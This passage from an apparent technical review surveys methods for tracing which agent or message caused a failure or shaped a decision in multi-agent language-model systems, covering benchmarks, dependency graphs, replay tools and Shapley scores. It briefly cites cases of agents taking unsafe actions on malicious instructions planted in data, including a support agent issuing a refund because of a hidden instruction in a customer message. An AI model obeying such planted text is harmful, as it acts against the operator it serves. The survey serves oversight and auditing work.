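The second formula is hard to apply literally because language models are random. A model gives almost every reply some probability, however small, so hardly any failure is inevitable before the last message. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking which agent had the explicit duty to catch the mistake. The answer then depends on the agents' job descriptions. If nobody had told the reviewer to check engineering claims, the engineer would still be at fault.

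### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a test set called Who&When from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 184 logs in two groups. The "hand-crafted" group contains 58 logs from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team. The other 126 logs are "algorithm-generated", meaning that a program called CaptainAgent assembled a different team for each. The tasks are questions that take several steps of searching and reasoning. Human experts labelled each log with the responsible agent, the step and a written reason, and discussed the labels over several rounds until they agreed.

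Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of questioning a language model. They gave it the whole log at once, revealed the log step by step until the model picked a step, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Stronger reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, were not accurate enough for practical use either.

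Part of the gap arises because a log has far fewer agents than steps, which makes the agent easier to guess. The gap also means that a program can name the right agent for the wrong reason. The launch director might receive the answer "engineer, message 2" and check the list of tests, when the engineer's misleading claim was in message 5.

### Logs that include what each agent read

Who&When records what the agents wrote, but not the prompts they received. Chen and colleagues reviewed its 184 cases and concluded that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably identify the fault from the outputs alone.

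In a variant of the launch example, the engineer does mention the heater, but the controlling program cuts the warning when it shortens the message for the reviewer. If the log contained only outputs, the reviewer would seem to have ignored a plain warning. Readers would need the prompts as well to see that the warning never reached the reviewer.

Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs that records the full input to every model call, along with the tools, the agents' configuration and the system's design. The runs come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a programming system with a single agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. Their main method gave the model GPT-4o tools for looking up the input and output of any step. When it also had the correct answer to the task, it named the right agent in 65.9% of cases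 and the right step in 30.3%. When the researchers removed the prompts and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Removing only the correct answer reduced them to 59.1% and 26.1%.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The method located the right step in 52% of cases when the mistake was in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it was in the first third, and that system's failures were concentrated near the start. A bad plan may look reasonable until a later step fails. The same could happen on a panel if the first speaker frames the question badly and everyone else argues sensibly within that frame.

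### Judging from a dependency graph

In several methods from 2026, a language model first turns the log into a graph showing which steps used which earlier results, then looks for the responsible agent. The graph is meant to separate the original mistake from later steps that inherited it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues developed CHIEF, which divides the run into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and produced. A model then describes what a correct result would look like for each subtask. Working back from the end, CHIEF flags the subtasks, agents and steps that don't match, and applies a series of rules to assign responsibility. If a step received sound inputs and produced a bad output, the fault lies in that step. If a planner keeps issuing the same command despite repeated errors, the planner is responsible, but if it changes its strategy sensibly and the executor still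 fails, the executor is responsible. CHIEF doesn't count mistakes that a later step corrected.

Giving the model only the graph had mixed effects. On the algorithm-generated logs, it improved accuracy on both agents and steps. On the hand-crafted logs, it raised step accuracy from 5.2% to 19.0% but lowered agent accuracy from 50.0% to 37.9%. Combining the graph with both the descriptions of correct results and the rules produced the best results. An overseer who has a message graph but no guidance on how to read it may have a similar problem.

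Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace errors backwards and then forwards through a run. Their method, EMFA, finds the step where the failure became visible and follows the graph back to every step that fed into it. It then moves forward through those steps and marks where an error entered, where an agent passed it on or changed it, and where someone corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A model then picks, from at most four candidates, the one whose repair it predicts would have made the run succeed.

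Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, also allow for failures with several joint causes. If no single correction would have rescued the run, they choose the step whose correction would have reduced the failure most. To estimate this, a model writes a corrected version of the log. For each step i, the program joins the corrected steps up to i to the original steps after i, has a model predict the outcome, and measures the similarity S(i) between that outcome and the right answer. The credit for correcting step i is

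ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

This is the benefit of correcting step i once all earlier steps are correct, which can differ from the benefit of correcting step i alone.

In one example, three agents had to find the character missing from a piece of Unlambda code. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. The team gave the wrong answer. DCFA selected step 12 because correcting it had a greater estimated benefit than correcting either earlier step.

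### Which scores are comparable

The table gives results on Who&When, in per cent. "Whole log at once" is the simplest of the original methods.

| Method | Correct answer supplied | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once | No | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
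| CHIEF | No | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | No | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| CHIEF | Yes | 77.6 | 29.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |
| DCFA, average of six models | Yes | Not reported | 20.7 | Not reported | 44.8 |

The fairest comparison is between CHIEF and EMFA when neither has the correct answer, although they ran on different language models. EMFA's lead of 3.45 percentage points in step accuracy on the hand-crafted logs is a difference of two logs out of 58, which is weak evidence about which method is better. Both are far more accurate on steps than the whole-log method, but their lead over GraphTracer, a model trained for attribution in 2025, is smaller. GraphTracer's step accuracy was about 28% on hand-crafted logs and 44% on algorithm-generated ones. DCFA had the correct answer, so its scores are comparable with CHIEF's second row rather than with EMFA's.

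The gap between accuracy in naming the agent and accuracy in naming the step has narrowed on the short logs but remains wide on the long ones. EMFA named the right agent but the wrong step in roughly two out of five hand-crafted logs. Newer language models don't always do better. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and worse results with three more recent models.

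TraceElephant's 30.3% on steps and CHIEF's 29.3% measure different things, because the logs, the available information and the definition of the responsible step all differ. The 63.3% on steps that Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) report in *ASCon* is even less comparable. They trained a model specifically for attribution and tested it on another collection, TracerTraj, where even the simple whole-log method reached 20.5%.

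### Who introduced a claim and who relayed it

An overseer may want to trace one claim without asking who was at fault. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) let the user ask about an action, such as which policy it rested on or where a number in it came from. The answer gives the source, which is the step where the relevant basis first took effect, and lists in order the intermediate steps that carried, transformed or applied it. Different questions about the same action can have different sources. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, for example, the permission to cancel may come from company policy and the booking number from the customer.

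For the launch, the director could ask what answered the objection about the valve. The source would be the engineer's message 5, and the reviewer's message 7 would be an intermediate step that relayed the claim. The method labels steps, not agents, but the program can look up who wrote each step if the transcript has reliable speaker labels.

Liu and colleagues do this with small models that anyone can download, so they need no access to the model that acted. The small model reads the history and compares the real action with an alternative that lacks the detail in question, for example an update to an address that doesn't commit to a particular postcode. The program calculates how sensitive the model's preference is to each token of the history, a(i), and how closely the token's meaning matches the question, R(i). The score of a step with n tokens is

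score = (1/√n) · Σ a(i) · exp(R(i)/τ), summed over the tokens of the step

where a smaller τ gives more weight to the match with the question. Dividing by √n keeps long messages from winning through length alone. Three small models each rank the steps. If they agree on the top one, it becomes the source, and if not, another model chooses among their leading candidates.

On 1,041 test questions, this system found the labelled source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model that simply read the log. The system found the source for 94.8% of unsafe actions, often a malicious instruction planted in the data, but for only 36.5% of specific values such as a postcode, compared with Claude's 67.7%. In nearly three-quarters of its errors on such values, the system picked a later mention of the information instead of the step that had established it. An overseer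 would use the system to avoid this mistake of confusing a relayer with the originator.

Even correctly naming the responsible agent shows only which agent first put a claim into the transcript, since another agent on the same model might have made the same claim anyway.

### Reading is not testing

All these methods use the transcript to judge what would have happened if an error had been corrected. Liao and colleagues state that EMFA relies on a model's assessment and does not rerun the system, consistent with how experts labelled Who&When. A high score therefore shows that a program's answers match the experts', but both could be wrong about whether the correction would have worked.

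Chen and colleagues found that many failures stem from the design of the system. Such runs may have no decisive error. Because correcting one step may not lead to success, in one experiment they replayed only a few steps after correcting a suspected mistake, rather than running the tasks to the end. The replay raised accuracy on steps from 30.3% to 33.3%.

The experts don't always agree either. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between their three annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Before discussion, it was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. In Liu and colleagues' study, at least one of two reviewers questioned the labelled source in 17.6% of cases, always because another source was also plausible. Discussion produced a single label, but the logs remained ambiguous. A program's accuracy therefore depends partly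 on whether it resolves ambiguous cases the way the experts did.

Wang, Wu and colleagues describe one such difficult case. A task required something within a five-minute walk, and the team's result did not meet that condition. It was unclear whether the orchestrator had failed to pass the condition on properly or the web-browsing agent had neglected it. On a panel of personas, the agents' duties may be even harder to separate. The test sets consist mainly of research and programming tasks, in which agents have distinct jobs and a bad search or a broken file leaves a visible trace, which a weak argument may not.

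### Decisions that did not fail

Both definitions of the responsible step apply only to failures. If the launch succeeds, there is no failure to correct, so the formulas identify no step, even though the reviewer's concession may have influenced the approval just as much as in the run that ended in disaster. Failure attribution grew out of debugging and was never meant to show who shaped a sound decision. Qi and colleagues present it as a way to narrow down what a multi-agent system should change to improve itself.

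It also needs a standard of success that people accept. The benchmark questions have correct answers, but a panel may disagree about how much risk to take to save a contract. If two people would weigh that risk differently, calling the budget officer's argument an error just takes one side. A bad outcome doesn't show that the argument was an error, because a reasonable decision can fail through bad luck. Query-conditioned attribution avoids part of this problem because it works on successful runs, without labelling anything a mistake. But it finds where the basis of an action appeared in the log, and Liu and colleagues say explicitly that this does not establish what caused the acting model's choice.

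### Why use it anyway

Reading a log is defensible on practical grounds because it takes little compute and is often the only option. The system may have changed since the log was recorded, or it may have acted on websites and accounts that nobody can restore to their earlier state. Even where replay is possible, it takes more compute. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, CHIEF used about 55,000 tokens per hand-crafted log, while FAMAS, a method that runs the failed task repeatedly and compares the results, used about 432,000.

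FAMAS, the more expensive method, did better on those long logs, naming the right step in 41.4% of them, against 29.3% for CHIEF. On the shorter algorithm-generated logs, it was right in only 23.8%, against CHIEF's 52.0%. At these error rates, neither method is a sound basis for holding one agent, or the person who configured it, responsible. The developers of DCFA warn against using their method as an automated mechanism for judgement or accountability.

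Listing candidates is a more realistic use. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the best of the three small models ranked the labelled source first in 57% of cases and in its top five in 87%. An overseer with a log of fifty messages could first read the top five in full, then save any re-runs for those that still look suspicious.

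## Re-running the conversation with an agent or a message changed

Replaying a conversation can test whether a message that looked important in the log affected what came after it. A program keeps the conversation fixed up to a chosen turn, deletes or replaces one message, and has the agents write everything after it again. Suppose the launch director suspects that message 5, in which the engineer reports last year's cold test, influenced the later discussion. The program loads messages 1 to 4 unchanged, skips message 5 and has the agents continue from there. One new run is weak evidence, because the agents' replies vary randomly between runs.

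The program therefore repeats the shortened conversation, say 50 times, and counts the approvals. It also runs the conversation 50 times from the same point with message 5 in place, since the original log contains only one result with the message. If the panel approves in 40 of the 50 runs with the message and in 25 without it, the estimated influence of message 5 is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) measured how one player's way of speaking changed the other agents' decisions in a social-deduction game. The program played 30 games, saved the state at the start of each in-game day, and replayed the day with one player's speech rewritten. Because the model's replies varied from run to run, it also replayed each day without rewriting, as a control. Control and rewritten replays used the same stored replies up to the first rewritten speech, which ruled out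 chance differences before that point.

Re-running only the agent that decides saves a lot of computation. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) does this by deleting selected messages from the deciding agent's prompt and sampling its response again. A predicted reduction counts as confirmed if the response becomes at most half as frequent and the two 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. A fall in the approval rate from 0.8 to 0.5 would therefore not count, even if it was clearly more than chance. The later messages stay as they were, so the method captures only a message's direct effect on the deciding agent.

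### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's Causal Agent Replay is an open-source tool that automates these experiments. It represents a run as a series of steps. At each step the agent has a state (its instructions, tools and history), draws an action from the model and receives a result. A user-supplied function scores the final outcome between 0 and 1. At a chosen step, the tool can redraw the action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from then on. The agent then makes all later decisions afresh.

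The tool's basic estimate uses redrawing. For each step k of a run that ended badly, it keeps the earlier steps, has the model act again at step k, and continues to the end K times:

effect of step k = 1 − P(bad outcome, with step k and everything after it redrawn)

This estimate can mislead because redrawing message 1 of the launch discussion also gives the safety reviewer another chance to stand firm in message 7. Message 1 may then appear to matter even if the budget officer writes the same thing every time. To address this, Shah chooses the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero, which the paper calls the point of commitment. If redrawing message 7 often leads to postponement but redrawing message 8 almost never does, the tool selects message 7. This method is closer to finding when failure became inevitable than to finding the earliest decisive error.

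Redrawing a message measures how much the outcome depended on chance at that step, which can differ from how much the message influenced the outcome. For example, if the budget officer's instructions make it mention the contract penalty every time, redrawing its message changes almost nothing, even if the penalty strongly sways the other agents. To measure the effect of the penalty argument, the director would have to edit the message or force a different one.

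Shah tested the tool on small artificial models whose correct answers were known. The tool found the one pivotal step in a three-step model. In another model, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The single-step effects added up to more than the true total, because each step received credit for the joint failure. The tool's Shapley estimate, which averages over combinations of steps, gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about 0. These estimates summed to 0.909, close to the true total of 0.91.

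In the language-model demonstration, a customer-support agent gave a refund because of an instruction hidden in a customer's message. The tool identified the step where the agent decided on the refund, rather than the later step that issued it. All these tests concern single agents, and the demonstrations use simulated tools because issuing real refunds during a replay would be unacceptable. A debate has a similar structure, but Shah's results don't show how well the method works when several personas respond to one another.

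Shah does not report how much computation the tool needs, but the design allows a rough estimate. The launch discussion has eight messages, so 50 continuations from each would take 400 partial runs. A run takes eight model calls if message 1 is redrawn, falling to one for message 8, so the total is 1,800 calls. The computation for the Shapley estimate can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the tool samples combinations at random and stops when it reaches a set budget.

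### When a changed outcome proves little

In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) used AGDebugger's state restoration to correct false claims made by a scientific agent. The agent had failed on 141 of 346 questions about proteins. A second agent checked its claims against the literature, and a third replaced false ones with corrections. The original agent then continued from the corrected step. If it failed again, the program tried other corrections until one worked or the attempts ran out. This repaired 65 of the 141 failures. Feng and colleagues treat a successful correction as proof that the false claim caused the failure.

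A repair is weaker evidence than that, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any correction. If it has a 20% chance of reaching the right answer each time it continues from a given step, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Showing that the correction helped would require comparing the corrected attempts with the same number of attempts in which the false claim stayed in place.

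The launch director wants to know what would have happened in this particular discussion without the engineer. Even a large number of runs shows only how often the panel approves when the engineer is absent. Statisticians call the director's question counterfactual and the one the runs answer interventional. Answering the counterfactual question requires an assumption about which chance events would have stayed the same.

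Some methods infer the random draws behind the tokens that the model chose and reuse them in the altered situation. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) give an example where this goes wrong in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*. An agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the altered game it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the draws makes the agent more likely to choose option 2 again, although its original choice was cautious. Pona and colleagues instead classify the choice by its meaning, such as cautious or courageous, and carry that meaning over to the altered game.

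This method depends on choosing a suitable classification. For most overseers, the approval rate over many runs is easier to defend, provided they word the result accurately. They can fairly report that the panel approves about half the time without the engineer, but not that this particular launch would have been postponed without the engineer.

### Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values

The program compares whole agents by running the panel with different members. Let v(C) be the approval rate when the set of agents C takes part. The summarising agent always takes part, and if no other agents do, it decides from the question alone. The rates in the table are invented.

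| Agents taking part | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Budget officer | 0.7 |
| Engineer | 0.5 |
| Safety reviewer | 0.2 |
| Budget officer and engineer | 0.9 |
| Budget officer and safety reviewer | 0.5 |
| Engineer and safety reviewer | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.8 |

The leave-one-out score of agent i compares the full panel N with the panel that lacks that agent:

leave-one-out(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

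- Budget officer: 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6
- Engineer: 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3
- Safety reviewer: 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine that the agents join an empty panel one at a time, and that each gets credit for the change in the approval rate when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With n agents, this is

φ(i) = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

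where the sum covers every set C that doesn't contain i, and |C| is the number of agents in C. The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in C have joined before i.

Three agents can join in six orders. The engineer comes first in two of them and changes the rate by 0. In one order it follows the budget officer alone and adds 0.2, and in another it follows the safety reviewer alone and adds 0. It comes last in the remaining two and adds 0.3 each time. The average is (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 6, or about 0.133. The same calculation gives the other values.

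| Agent | Joins first (two orders) | Joins second (one order each) | Joins last (two orders) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget officer | +0.2 | +0.4 after the engineer, +0.3 after the reviewer | +0.6 | 0.383 |
| Engineer | 0 | +0.2 after the budget officer, 0 after the reviewer | +0.3 | 0.133 |
| Safety reviewer | −0.3 | −0.2 after the budget officer, −0.3 after the engineer | −0.1 | −0.217 |

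The Shapley values add up to 0.3, the difference between the full panel's approval rate and the rate with no agents. The leave-one-out scores add up to 0.8, so they can't be shares of that difference.

The two scores differ because the leave-one-out score uses only the "joins last" column. The reviewer lowers approval by 0.3 when it joins an empty panel, but by only 0.1 when the other two are there to outweigh or answer its objection. The engineer shows the opposite pattern, with no effect alone and its largest effect when it joins last. The leave-one-out score is closer to the meaning of influence used so far for the approval that the launch director signed, because all three agents took part. The Shapley value averages an agent's effect over possible panels, including ones that never met.

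Neither score separates the effects of an agent's individual messages. Removing the reviewer removes both its objection and its later concession, so the score could be −0.1 even if the concession did a great deal to secure the approval. To find out whether it did, the director would have to replay the conversation and change only message 7, or part of it.

The meaning of a Shapley value's sign also depends on what v measures. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) takes a negative value to mean that an agent makes the system perform worse, and proposes penalising such agents in training. That makes sense when v measures success at a task. Here v is the approval rate, so a negative value means only that the reviewer makes postponement more likely, which is the right outcome if the valve is faulty.

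### An influential agent that often lost the auction

*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied Shapley values to a working system of four agents, which run on models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). For each task, every agent submits a short plan as its bid, and all four agents grade the plans. A formula weighs each plan's expected value against its cost, and the agent whose plan has the best balance does the task. In the full system, cheaper agents can also improve their bids by drawing on earlier auctions.

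The researchers measured accuracy with every combination of agents. Without the memory of earlier auctions, the largest agent had the highest Shapley value at every level of difficulty, on both search and programming tasks. Its share of the total ranged from 28.7% on the easiest programming tasks to 65.8% on the hardest. But it wasn't always selected most often, so a display that counted completed tasks would have understated its importance.

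Alazraki and colleagues attribute the difference to the largest agent's grading of other agents' plans. That is plausible, but their calculation removes an agent from bidding, grading and memory at once, so it can't show which role mattered. Barring the largest agent only from grading would test the explanation. The largest agent's share also fell in every category once the agents could use the memory, so an agent's score in one system may not hold in another.

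### How many runs the scores need

An approval rate from 50 runs is only an estimate. For two independent estimates p and q, each from n runs, the standard error of their difference is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n ]

For the safety reviewer, p = 0.8, q = 0.9 and n = 50, which gives a standard error of about 0.07. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from −0.24 to 0.04. It includes zero, so the director can't tell from these runs whether removing the reviewer would change the approval rate. About 200 runs per condition would be needed to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of this size. The intervals for the other two leave-one-out scores exclude zero, running from 0.12 to 0.48 for the engineer and from 0.44 to 0.76 for the budget officer.

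With 50 runs for each of the eight combinations, the reviewer's Shapley value of −0.217 has an interval of about −0.30 to −0.13, which excludes zero. The value draws on more runs than a comparison on the full panel alone, and it includes smaller panels, where the reviewer has a stronger effect. The director could then say that the reviewer tends to push panels towards postponement, but not that it did so on the full panel.

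The number of combinations to run for Shapley values doubles with every added agent. With five agents and 50 runs per combination, all 32 combinations take 1,600 runs, while leave-one-out takes 300 (50 with everyone and 50 without each agent). With ten agents, the figures are 51,200 and 550. *Agents that Matter* (2026) reports the dollar cost of removing agents and re-running the system on several benchmarks. On PlanCraft, leave-one-out scores cost $213.40 and Shapley values cost $704.58. On BrowseComp-Plus, the costs were $1,857.24 and $4,164.96.

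Sampling only some of the joining orders, as Shah's tool does, requires less computation but adds another source of error. Shah also warns against storing the estimate for one combination and reusing it in every order. The repeated figures would look like independent confirmation, and the confidence interval would be too narrow.

### What "removing" an agent means

A program can remove the safety reviewer by skipping its turns, but this also changes the speaking order, the number of messages and, under a majority vote, the number of votes. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), agents who spoke later had more influence, measured as the similarity between an agent's preferred budget and the group's final one. If order also matters in the launch panel, removing one speaker may change the others' influence, and the reviewer's score will include that change.

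Replacing an agent's messages with neutral filler keeps the order of turns intact. The reviewer might say "I have nothing to add" at each turn, although the summarising agent could take that as consent. For each decision in games between agents, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) builds seven versions of the prompt with the same earlier history. One contains the partner's real message, one has no message, and one has a fixed dummy text in the same format. Comparing the dummy text with no message shows the effect of receiving any message, and comparing the real message with the dummy text shows the effect of its content.

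Another option is to replace the reviewer with a different persona, which tests whether the safety role mattered or any third voice would have had the same effect. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) swaps an agent's persona and memory independently, in all four combinations. In the launch example, the program could give the reviewer a new role but keep its memory of the discussion, or keep the role and change its memory.

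Suppose the panel originally approves 80% of the time. It approves 90% of the time when the reviewer is silent, 96% when the reviewer says it has nothing to add, and 80% when another cautious persona takes its place. The reviewer's score is then −0.1, −0.16 or 0, respectively. All three scores are correct, but each compares the reviewer with a different replacement, so a display should state the replacement next to the score.

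Rewriting a prompt may in itself change a model's answer. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested for this with a sham edit, which rewrites the text but keeps its meaning. They took 160 points that agents had apparently drawn from earlier messages and had each agent answer again, three times per condition. The point appeared in 95.8% of answers with the original text, 96.0% after a sham edit, and 2.1% after an edit that removed its apparent source. The drop was therefore due to the missing content, not the rewriting.

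Deleted content can also return. If the program removes the objection about the valve and the agents rewrite the rest of the conversation, the engineer may raise the same problem. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied this in the written reasoning of single models. They counted how many times a program had to resample the text to remove a sentence's content, and measured the sentence's effect only when that content was fully absent. In decision-making tasks, inserting text that the model had not written produced small and unstable effects. Resampling until the model itself wrote something with the desired property worked better. For the launch, the program could draw several versions of message 3 from the reviewer and use one that doesn't mention the valve.

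### Agents that make the same point

Jiang and colleagues quantify the problem of duplicate agents with an example in which three agents give identical perfect answers, any one of which is enough to earn the system 14 points. Each agent gets a leave-one-out score of 0 but a Shapley value of 14/3, or about 4.67. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves a similar result for duplicate attempts by one model at the same problem.

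When agents need each other, leave-one-out gives them too much credit in total. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one agent gives up 1 point to pull a lever so that another can open a door and win 10. Together they gain 9 points, and neither can gain anything alone. Leave-one-out credits each agent with 9 points, or 18 in total, while the Shapley value gives each 4.5.

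An overseer can check for duplication by removing suspected duplicates together, without calculating Shapley values. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* uses this logic. If several messages make the same point, deleting the strongest one should have a limited effect, while deleting the whole group should have a large one. In the launch example, removing the budget officer lowers the approval rate from 0.8 to 0.2, and removing the engineer as well leaves it at 0.2, so the two are not duplicates. The engineer raises the approval rate only when the budget officer is also there.

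Shapley values can also mislead when agents are duplicated. If a designer adds a second safety reviewer with the same instructions, the two share the credit, and a chart with one bar per agent may make safety look less important than before. Adding up the scores for each role avoids this.

### Asking agents to ignore one another

*Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes IntrospecLOO, which uses less computation because it doesn't require a new debate. After a normal debate, the program asks each remaining agent to rethink its answer while disregarding one named agent. The resulting change in the group's result approximates the leave-one-out score.

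For N agents and T rounds, suppose the question takes Q tokens, each reply R tokens and the extra instruction C tokens. By the researchers' count, testing one agent takes

new debate: (N − 1) · [Q + R(N − 2)(T − 1) + RT]

extra round: (N − 1) · (C + R)

With five agents, three rounds, a 200-token question, 300-token replies and a 50-token instruction, a new debate uses 11,600 tokens and the extra round uses 1,400. The second formula leaves out rereading the old transcript, so the saving is smaller if the provider charges for that. *Agents that Matter* reports that introspective leave-one-out scores on PlanCraft cost $3.24, compared with $213.40 for scores from actually removing agents.

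Cui and colleagues tested IntrospecLOO on school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short biographies. The stronger agents ran on GPT-3.5 and the weaker ones on Baichuan2-7B, both models from 2023. In groups of three to five agents with one weak member, the researchers left out one strong agent. IntrospecLOO and a new debate without that agent changed the group's accuracy in the same direction in six of nine settings. In two of the other three, the new debate changed accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, which is well within the noise.

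A larger discrepancy appeared in a group with one strong agent and three weak ones. The full group answered 56.8% of the mathematics questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 32.0% in a new debate without the strong agent, but IntrospecLOO estimated it at 46.8%. Under IntrospecLOO, the weak agents had already read the strong agent's answers, and telling them to disregard those answers apparently didn't undo the benefit.

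The same problem would arise with the launch panel. Even if the program tells the summarising agent to ignore the safety reviewer, the engineer's remark about the cold test stays in the transcript, and it makes little sense without the objection it answers. IntrospecLOO therefore measures how well agents can ignore a message they have already read. Newer models may be better at this, but finding out would require comparing their results with those from actually removing the message.

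### Calculating credit from a single run

Jiang and colleagues work out each agent's contribution from the transcript, without re-running the conversation. A language model divides the transcript into separate points and traces each valuable point in the final answer back to the agents whose work it depended on. The program turns these dependencies into a logical rule and calculates Shapley values from it. They call this a semantic cooperative game because it derives the value of each combination of agents from the meaning of the text.

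In their medical example, agent A extracts a patient's symptoms and agent B infers a heart attack from them. Agent C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the patient's record. The rule for reaching the diagnosis is "(A and B) or C". If the diagnosis is worth 10 points, C gets 20/3, or about 6.67, because in two-thirds of the joining orders it joins before A and B are both present. A and B get 5/3 each. If an agent merely rewords a point that already reached the answer by another route, the program drops the detour through that agent and gives the agent no credit.

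The researchers compared this method with full Shapley calculations on 50 medical questions with three agents. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The single-run method scored 0.814, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out, and needed an average of 13.7 model calls per question instead of 95.9. With four agents, its score fell to 0.665. The agents in this experiment worked separately on different parts of the question, and the program combined their answers, so the result is weak evidence about panels whose members try to persuade one another.

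A further test used four kinds of workflow in which agents did build on one another's work. The single-run scores correlated well with the loss in quality when the researchers removed an agent (0.81 on average) or inserted substantial errors into its output (0.87). The exceptions included agents that contributed little content but were placed where an error could ruin the whole result. A summarising agent that mostly repeats what others have said could be one example.

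The method works best when the final answer contains many identifiable points, as a medical recommendation does. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it has trouble with support that is implicit, negated or hidden by later text. The safety reviewer's concession in message 7 is one example, because the withdrawn objection leaves no point in the final answer for the program to trace.

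## Controlled experiments on how one agent changes another's answer

Replaying one discussion shows how a message affected that discussion. To learn which parts of a message change other agents' answers in general, researchers run thousands of discussions and control what each agent reads. *Who Convinced Whom?* (October 2026) reports an unusually detailed experiment of this kind. Several of its findings contradict what a reader would likely conclude from a transcript.

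### The same agents with and without a debate

The researchers assembled 2,400 questions in three equal groups: knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgment, and safety and refusal. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. The rest, such as whether legislators should face strict term limits, have none, so a changed answer shows influence but can't be scored as right or wrong.

Three agents, all copies of one model, first answer the question separately. In each later round, every agent reads the question and all three agents' last responses, then answers again. The main debates have three such rounds. The researchers ran them with three open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

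Agents also change many answers when they are only asked to reconsider, so the experiment includes a control condition called reflection. In this condition, the same agents reconsider the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses. The difference in results between debate and reflection is the effect of communication.

Counting changed answers would miss a message that almost changed one, so the researchers also used a finer measure. If an agent previously answered X and a peer who disagrees answered Y, then

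adoption margin = log p(Y) − log p(X)

where p is the probability that the model gives each option at the point where it must name its answer. Suppose the safety reviewer in the launch example gives "postpone" a probability of 0.8 and "approve" 0.2. The margin is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. If the two options are equally likely after the engineer's message, the margin is 0 and the message has shifted it by 1.39 logits. A shift of one logit multiplies the odds of Y against X by about 2.7.

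### Answers that changed before the reasoning began

An agent in a debate usually writes its reasoning before its answer. To test whether the reasoning produced the answer, the researchers took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, deleted the reasoning, and made the model answer immediately after reading the round's messages. If this forced answer matched the agent's changed answer, the change was fixed before the agent wrote anything.

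| Model | Changes already fixed, debate | Changes already fixed, reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma | 48.5% | 12.6% |

When an agent working alone changes its answer, it mostly does so while writing. In a debate, about half or more of the changes come before the writing starts. The pattern is weakest in Llama. Of the questions with changes in both conditions, 64% had a higher share of changes before writing in debate for Llama, 87% for Qwen and 86% for Gemma.

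A further check on Qwen is harder to interpret. When the researchers replaced the deleted reasoning with neutral filler, the gap between debate and reflection stayed at 47 percentage points. When they replaced it with reasoning about a different question, the gap shrank to 4.6 points, and they conclude that unrelated reasoning doesn't preserve the effect. But most of the narrowing came from the reflection figure, which rose from 22.3% to 48.0%, while the debate figure fell only from 65.4% to 52.6%. It is unclear why unrelated reasoning would raise the reflection figure.

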